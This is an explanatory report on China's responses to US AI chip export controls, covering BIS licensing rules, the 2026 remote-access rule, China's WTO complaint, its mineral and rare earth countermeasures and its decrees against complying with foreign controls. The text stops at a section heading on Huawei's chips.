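# China's positions on AI chip export controls and international AI safety agreements

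## What are AI compute controls, and who speaks for China?

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and China has objected throughout. China is also preparing its own export controls on AI technology. It calls for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, and in 2026 it agreed to hold talks with the United States on the risks and benefits of AI.

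Compute is the processing power that AI chips supply, and a compute control is a government measure that limits who can obtain it. The American controls are export controls, which either forbid companies to send listed goods, technology or services abroad or make them apply for a licence first.

### Why chips are a point of control

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might get 40 per cent of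 that in practice. At that rate, one H200 would need about 2,850 years to train the model, while 16,000 linked together would need a little over two months. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, as do the experiments that come before a big training run.

Very few companies can make such chips. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those designs. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, while Japanese and American firms supply much of the other factory equipment. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off a buyer, which they could not do with an algorithm that anyone can copy. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, argued for tighter controls in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and called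 chipmaking equipment the United States' most decisive leverage in its technology competition with China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the leverage will not last, because smugglers move chips through third countries and developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more hardware. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Efficiency does matter, but a laboratory with ten times the chips can use the same efficient methods at ten times the scale. Chatham House also acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

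### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules and keeps the list of controlled items. It grades AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Since 2022, the main threshold for control has been a TPP of 4,800. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia built for Chinese customers, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,400.

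Exporting a chip above the threshold requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a "presumption of denial", BIS usually refuses the application, while under case-by-case review it weighs each sale separately. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions. The chip's TPP must be under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States, and they must not delay American customers' orders. The Chinese recipient must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

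Controls also depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutes to which suppliers may not send specified items without a licence, whatever the items' performance. For advanced chips, BIS also considers who owns the customer, so a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 2026, after questions arose about whether Chinese firms had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries, as Quartz (2026) reported. As a result, a Chinese company may have a fair chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai, while its Malaysian subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

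Finally, American controls can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Lawyers call this extraterritorial control, and Beijing calls it "long-arm jurisdiction". According to the law firm Akin Gump, an item falls under the rules if it originates in the United States, passes through the country, or contains more than a minimal share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. It applied to about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software that the German company Bosch shipped to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

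### American chip controls since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad package of AI chip export controls on 7 October 2022. It required licences for advanced AI chips and for goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and it restricted the equipment and American expertise China could use to make its own advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as the reasons. It also mentioned China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which Chinese critics of the controls would see as the real target.

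The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but exchanged data more slowly. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on processing power relative to a chip's area, a change meant to cover both products, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The same package also introduced the worldwide licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Nvidia responded by designing the H20.

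In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule capped the computing power that most countries could buy, though companies there could avoid the caps by accepting security and human rights standards, according to The Japan Times's *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also controlled the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models. The rule never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal and told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule was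 formally repealed eighteen months later.

US policy towards China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. That December Trump went further and offered China the H200, again in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped, without giving a reason. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved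 H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Beijing had also been restricting imports.

On 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to the same hardware. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre abroad, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity in this way was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for the chips in such data centres above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H200s. It also formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

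The controls have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. By late 2026 the US government was willing to consider allowing the sale to China of a chip with more than three times the 2022 performance threshold, while it worked to close indirect routes through subsidiaries and rented data centres.

### Four kinds of international commitment

Chip controls are unilateral. Governments can also try to manage AI together through several instruments, and China's willingness to join depends partly on which one is proposed.

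A political declaration records what governments say they believe or intend. It creates no legal duty, and usually nobody checks whether the signatories keep to it. China signed one of the best known, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, in November 2023.

A treaty binds its parties in international law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, must ratify important treaties. A treaty can be binding without being enforceable, because enforcement depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying, and many treaties provide for little of it. China took no part in negotiating the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024.

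Technical standards can matter more in daily business. Engineers and officials from national standards bodies write them in organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, to define things like how a company should test or document an AI system. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But World Trade Organization rules generally oblige members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that influences a standard can also influence other countries' laws.

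A bilateral channel is an arrangement for two governments to talk, such as the China-US AI Dialogue agreed in 2026. They can use it to discuss matters too sensitive for a large conference, and they need not produce any text. Such channels are also easy to suspend. In July 2024, for example, Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### Who speaks for China, and how much it counts

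Five institutions come up repeatedly in what follows.

- The Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy, represents China in UN negotiations and answers foreign journalists at regular briefings.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responds to foreign export controls and administers China's own.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet at home, including the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public.
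- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, drafts the Five-Year Plans and steers investment in industries and infrastructure, data centres among them.
- The People's Liberation Army decides how to develop and use military AI under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs; the Ministry of National Defence handles its dealings with foreigners.

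Xi, the Communist Party leader and president, outranks them all. His speeches are the best evidence of the direction officials must follow, and officials repeat phrases from them in documents for years. The speeches are much weaker evidence of what China would accept in a negotiation, because they seldom discuss specific terms. Plans have more practical effect than speeches. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that the current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, binds government bodies across the country, and that fiscal and industrial policy must be consistent with it. Local regulations that contradict national ones are invalid, so a city's AI rules are poor evidence of Beijing's position.

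A ministry statement gives China's official position on the day it is issued. Responding to the remote-access rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", a stock phrase for using security as a pretext to restrict trade, and promised "necessary measures". His statement is an authoritative account of China's objection, but it does little to predict what China will do, because "necessary measures" could describe almost any response, including a very mild one.

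An order in force is far more informative, because companies have to obey it. On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. Some of them covered goods made abroad in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). MOFCOM suspended these measures a month later under a truce with Washington, so even an order's current status needs checking.

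Draft rules deserve more caution because they can be changed or withdrawn. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed making companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of the data they used to train generative AI. The final version, issued three months later, required them only to take effective steps to improve the data. China's October 2026 proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its export control list is likewise evidence of what MOFCOM wants, but the final list may differ. American drafts are also subject to change. In March 2026 BIS withdrew a plan for worldwide chip licensing eight days after the press revealed it. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the episode in detail.

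That Fudan analysis is a scholar's article, the weakest kind of evidence. It portrays the United States as a gatekeeper that wants to decide which countries may build advanced AI. It is a good guide to how Chinese specialists argue, but it doesn't commit any ministry to a position. Official and academic views are easy to confuse in the Chinese press because they often appear together. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, published in Global Times, a newspaper belonging to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, presents Guo's statement of China's position beside the opinion of Chen Hong of East China Normal University, who attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments.

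## What are China's objections to American chip controls?

Chinese officials respond to each new American control in much the same words, making five arguments. They say Washington stretches the concept of national security, regulates companies in third countries without authority, breaks trade rules, disrupts supply chains and holds back China's development. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and only some would still apply if many countries adopted the controls together. Officials used all five on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access to chips, so that rule is a good test case.

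### What the remote-access rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review. Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the operator gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP of compute across all the chips involved. The provision covers companies from Macau and from 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also covers their subsidiaries elsewhere, under the same headquarters test that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces to November 2023.

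The threshold of about 760 H200s equals 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That many chips can run a model for many users, but 760 H200s would take nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Data centres that pool their computing count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several sites.

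Suppliers will find it hard to claim they didn't know. BIS expects them to collect the data centre operator's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the operator refuses to share these, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. It describes these operators as providing "significant" computing power but, as WilmerHale points out, does not define the word.

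A separate provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them to prohibited buyers. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exemption for transactions among preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

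The data-centre provision has one explicit exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The provision also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

### What the two ministries said

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering arbitrarily in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry also said the US restrictions on remote access to advanced chips departed from what the two presidents had agreed and undermined the international trade order and the stability of semiconductor supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).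 It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that Washington was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. He also warned of a response and, unlike MOFCOM, attached no condition to the warning.

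Xi was due to host Trump within days at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the trade truce was set to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. This timing may explain why MOFCOM paired its threat with an offer to talk. Neither ministry said which commitment Washington had supposedly broken, so this complaint is hard to assess.

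Guo said less when asked about an American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally. He replied only that China's position on American chips was consistent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026). On 23 November a journalist asked whether Beijing was negotiating to buy the less advanced chips that Trump said he wanted to sell. Guo referred to China's stated position, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

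### Is national security a pretext?

Beijing says that the United States calls ordinary commerce a security matter to hold back a competitor. It does not deny that a government may restrict trade for security reasons.

Good American evidence supports this. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, which quotes the speech, notes that the controls issued the following month were unusual because the United States acted alone, singled out one country, and restricted essentially commercial goods several stages earlier in the production chain than export controls normally reach.

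Washington's conduct since then has made its case harder to defend. The Trump administration offered to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a payment to the Treasury, which is awkward to reconcile with calling the chip a danger to national security.

The United States defends the controls by pointing to military use. BIS's first announcement in 2022 cited weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, and better autonomous military systems, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Such chips have no civilian version. The same hardware can train a translation model one week and run a weapons simulation the next, and the company that sold it can't tell how it is being used. The recommender exemption suggests that BIS does try to allow access to compute where it can identify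 a harmless use.

A defender of the H200 sales could reasonably say that an older chip, sold in limited numbers to screened customers, carries less risk than the newest one. But this is the approach of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had declared out of date.

Beijing is right that the controls aim at more than China's armed forces, but that doesn't show that security is a pretext. Sullivan described leadership in computing as a national security imperative in itself, and someone who believes AI will decide future wars has a sincere security reason to want the largest possible lead. The two governments disagree about how far national security extends, and neither Chinese statement of 17 November included a test for where legitimate security concerns end.

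### Who may regulate a data centre in Malaysia?

Beijing holds that Washington has no authority over business between Malaysia and China. An example would be a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and, with no objection from the Malaysian government, rents time on them to a developer in Hangzhou. The hardware would stay in Malaysia. Chen Hong, the East China Normal University scholar, told Global Times that the new rule turns American domestic controls into control over the world's digital infrastructure.

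American officials answer that the servers contain American technology, that conditions on its use apply wherever it goes, and that buyers who dislike the conditions can buy something else. The United States has long applied such conditions to re-exports, where a company in one foreign country ships American goods to another. BIS describes the remote-access rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

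The principle works less well here because BIS has changed the conditions after the sale. The rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre. BIS has also abandoned its earlier advice on rented compute. It now says its 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering a prohibition that had supposedly been there all along, unnoticed.

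American lawyers also doubt that BIS has the power to do this under American law. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing legislation supports every part of the rule. This objection is narrower than Beijing's, but a court could uphold it.

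Washington's concern about diversion has some basis, since Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced AI chips after the controls on China tightened. But "diversion" covers both smuggling chips into China without a licence, which was always illegal, and renting them in Johor, which appeared to be legal, at least as BIS enforced its rules. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing.

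"Coercion" fairly describes at least one part of the rule. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. But the countries affected may want some of this oversight themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

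Chen also calls the exemption for American companies discriminatory, and takes it as a sign that Washington is protecting its own firms. He is partly right, because an American company in Malaysia can import chips without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. But under the data-centre provision it needs a licence, like any other company, to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. The omission of data centres inside the United States is better evidence for Chen's suspicion, because a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips there that it can no longer rent freely in Malaysia. Washington could answer that it can supervise data centres in the United States far more closely than those in Malaysia.

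### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after the first ones were issued. In the dispute, DS615, China invokes WTO agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. Among other provisions, China cites the most-favoured-nation rule in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which requires a member to treat trade with all other members alike. A control aimed at China conflicts with that rule unless an exception applies.

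The relevant exception, GATT Article XXI, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, which include trade that supplies a military establishment, war, and any other "emergency in international relations". The United States reads this as leaving the judgement entirely to that member. When Taiwan asked to join the talks on DS615, citing its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue, USTR reserved its position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

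WTO panels have disagreed with that reading. In 2019 a panel held that it could examine whether the circumstances listed in Article XXI existed. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its chip complaint, another panel rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, in a case that China had brought. The Biden administration refused to accept the ruling.

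Chips would be a harder case for China than steel because they are more directly connected to military computing, and Article XXI covers goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". The United States would still have to explain how a sale to an online retailer fits that description. The outcome is uncertain, and a ruling may never come. Consultations are only the first stage of a WTO dispute, and USTR still listed DS615 as pending in January 2026, more than three years after it began. Even if China won before a panel, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear a case since December 2019 because Washington blocks appointments. The panel's ruling would then have no legal force.

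MOFCOM presumably knew all this when it filed its WTO complaint. It called legal action necessary to defend China's interests, according to The Sun's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs*. The complaint has brought no relief, but it puts China's objection on record in legal form and is easy to maintain.

### Supply chains

MOFCOM said in 2022, and again in 2026, that the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains. Chip production spans so many countries that a new American rule can easily disrupt companies with no connection to China. The remote-access rule, for example, restricts the chips that factories may release for designers whom BIS has not approved or authorised, and designers headquartered in Israel, an American ally, cannot qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers without prior approval. Ma Jihua, a Chinese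 telecoms analyst, predicts higher costs for Southeast Asia's digital economy.

These harms are real, but they don't make a control illegitimate. Every export control interrupts somebody's supply, and a government that takes the military risk seriously will think some disruption is justified. BIS has also tried to limit the damage, for example by leaving older kinds of chips largely outside the 2022 controls. The argument is more persuasive as a warning to other governments that depending on American technology is risky.

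### A right to development

The last argument is that hospitals, schools and factories will all depend on AI, so a country that cannot buy the chips will be poorer in many ways that have nothing to do with weapons. Xi made a similar appeal to developing countries in July 2026, when he spoke of preventing "historical injustice in AI" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

China began putting this idea into United Nations texts before the chip controls existed. In 2021, China and 26 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, sponsored a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 76/234 on 24 December 2021, by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second resolution, 77/96, on 7 December 2022, five days before the WTO complaint (UN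 General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2022).

The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), criticised "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It recognised an "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes, and asked the Secretary-General to collect members' views on which restrictions were undue. It does not mention AI or chips. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and because 85 countries voted against this one or abstained, it is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus.

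The wording closely follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The comparison doesn't entirely help China's case, because members without nuclear weapons also agree not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Those inspections give suppliers some assurance that a reactor is not serving a weapons programme. No treaty gives sellers of AI chips similar assurance.

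There is also disagreement, even among Chinese critics, about how much development the controls prevent. Chen says they make training AI in China more expensive but cannot stop its progress. If he is right, China has a complaint about expense and delay, which is much weaker than a complaint about being denied a right.

### Would the objections apply to multilateral controls?

China does not officially reject export controls in principle. It has its own, and the 2021 resolution reaffirms every state's duty to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But China's five arguments against the American controls differ widely in which controls they would rule out.

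In its argument about third countries, China objects to unilateral control. If Malaysia agreed to license the use of its own data centres, China might dislike the result, but it could no longer say that the United States was acting without authority.

The objection that security is being overstretched is about a control's purpose, so it could apply to controls imposed by a group of countries as easily as to those imposed by one. The Assembly went further in its 2021 text, calling for non-proliferation arrangements that are transparent and open to all states. That would rule out an arrangement limited to a few chip-producing countries. It also fits poorly with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, not including China, that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

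Two of China's arguments, those about supply chains and development, apply to almost any chip control. A joint embargo by every chip-making country would disrupt supply chains more than an American one does. The development argument is the broadest, because the Assembly also said that non-proliferation arrangements should ensure "no restrictions" on the peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Read literally, that forbids controls on civilian chips even under a universal treaty, although the Assembly accepted non-proliferation duties in the same resolution.

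Exporting countries gain no exemption from WTO rules merely by agreeing to act together. But Article XXI of the GATT protects action that a member takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. A chip control ordered by the Security Council would therefore be lawful under WTO rules, though China could veto such an order.

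## How has China responded to the chip controls?

Without waiting for the WTO, China restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need and wrote rules that punish companies for obeying foreign controls. It has also backed its own chipmakers, while Chinese AI companies rent American chips abroad. Yet since 2025 Beijing has often stopped those companies from buying chips that Washington had approved for sale to them, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the controls hold back China's development.

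### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In August 2023, ten months after the first American package of chip controls, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, according to Trivium China's *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024). It later added graphite and antimony. American buyers could still get the metals if China's Ministry of Commerce approved.

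On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration issued a third round of chip controls. The next day, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibited "in principle" all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. A separate clause banned exports of any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.

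In the notice, China also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these Chinese goods on to American buyers. According to the law firm GvW (2025), a German dealer who resold Chinese gallium to a civilian factory in Ohio would have broken Chinese law. This made China's control extraterritorial, like the American controls it had complained about to the WTO two years earlier.

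How much China's mineral export restrictions hurt depends on the mineral. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

### The rare earth rules of October 2025

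In April 2025, China put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products. It did so during the fight over President Trump's tariffs, so that step was not mainly about chips. The much broader rules of 9 October 2025 were more closely connected to chips. Mondaq reported that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry presented them partly as a response to an American rule of 29 September, which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on US restricted lists.

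The most ambitious of the October measures, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting listed goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths supplied at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. A $10,000 motor containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths would meet that threshold. Listed goods that foreign factories made from Chinese rare earths using the relevant Chinese technology also needed a permit. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration explaining these obligations, so that the controls would apply throughout the supply chain.

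MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for military use, and for companies on its control lists and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would decide case by case on permits for goods used to develop or make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to produce these chips. It would do the same for research on AI "with potential military uses". The leading AI chips are all well below 14 nanometres, so MOFCOM would have gained a say over supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's products.

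Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls these thresholds almost identical to those BIS uses against China. China also copied the weaknesses of the US rules. Nearly any capable AI model has potential military uses, and the notice didn't say how MOFCOM would tell a worrying project from a harmless one. Beijing makes much the same complaint about Washington.

### What the truce suspended

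Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. MOFCOM then suspended six of its October notices until 10 November 2026, and the December 2024 minerals ban until 27 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). The provisions on foreign-made goods were suspended before their start date of 1 December 2025, so they have never taken effect. In November 2026 China extended both suspensions by about two months.

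| Chinese measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter graphite checks | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use items to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare earth, battery and superhard material controls, including the 0.1 per cent rule | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

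The trade truce also expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says the latest extension pauses the measures aimed at the United States but leaves China's general licensing system in place. Licensing gives Beijing leverage even during a truce. American officials complained in November that rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly than expected.

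The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying the minerals. If such a bargain exists, it would explain why MOFCOM said the remote-access rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Washington says it was only closing loopholes.

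On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures over the rule, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Letting the suspension lapse on 27 November would have been an easy way to retaliate.

By early December, China had announced no countermeasure that it tied to the rule. The closest candidate is its export controls on advanced legged robots, announced on 30 November and due to take effect on 29 December. These could matter because Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. But The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. MOFCOM gave a different reason, that such robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times'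 *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026).

China also retaliates during truces, but on a smaller scale. On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM barred dealings with seven American organisations, most of them technology companies, and tightened reviews of drone exports to the United States. It also opened a national security investigation into imported office equipment, the first of its kind in foreign trade, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). China may yet respond to the remote-access rule with similar measures.

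### Penalties for obeying foreign controls

A company that follows American export controls may now be breaking Chinese law. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees that took effect immediately. Decree 834, on supply chains, allows officials to investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal business with Chinese ones. Officials can respond with trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). Decree 835 covers foreign laws that, in China's view, improperly apply outside the country that passed them. The Ministry of Justice can forbid people to comply with such laws, and the government can put those who "promote" or help implement them on a Malicious Entity List.

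In the Malaysian data centre example, if BIS refuses a licence and the operator cancels its contract with the Hangzhou developer, the developer might sue in a Chinese court, and the operator might end up on the list. If the operator keeps the contract, it risks losing access to American chips. It is unclear whether Decree 835 reaches that far, because China claims jurisdiction over conduct with an "appropriate connection" to the country and the decree doesn't define the phrase (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026). The decree also allows exemptions.

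The Ministry of Justice has so far used its new orders against the European Union, in May and August 2026, to block cooperation with investigations of foreign subsidies to Chinese companies. A court case is closer to the data-centre example. A Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver goods because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese sender, and the Shanghai Maritime Court ordered it to pay compensation, even though Singaporean law governed the contract. China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling in June as a model.

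On 30 November the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative jointly warned American businesses about the decrees. The warning covered both decrees and four later ones, on outbound investment and technology transfers (837), critical minerals (839), border controls (841) and intellectual property in chip designs (842), according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). Decree 841 lets the government stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break its export control rules and endanger industrial or technological security. "China will claim that these are routine measures; they are not," the agencies wrote, according to The Standard (2026).

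MOFCOM replied the next day that the rules were defensive and did not target any particular country. It accused Washington of double standards and said American measures, including the remote-access rule, were the real source of business risk, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

The charge has some merit. The United States demands that foreign companies obey its export controls, then objects when China penalises them for doing so. Since the 1970s, American law has also penalised companies for cooperating with certain foreign boycotts, notably the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Morgan Lewis finds that much of the April package consolidates tools China had developed since 2020, which partly supports MOFCOM's description of it as ordinary lawmaking.

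But the Malicious Entity List is new, and so is China's claim to jurisdiction over conduct abroad with an undefined connection to China. These measures are hard to call purely defensive, and which government acted first makes little practical difference to a company caught between the two.

### Huawei's chips

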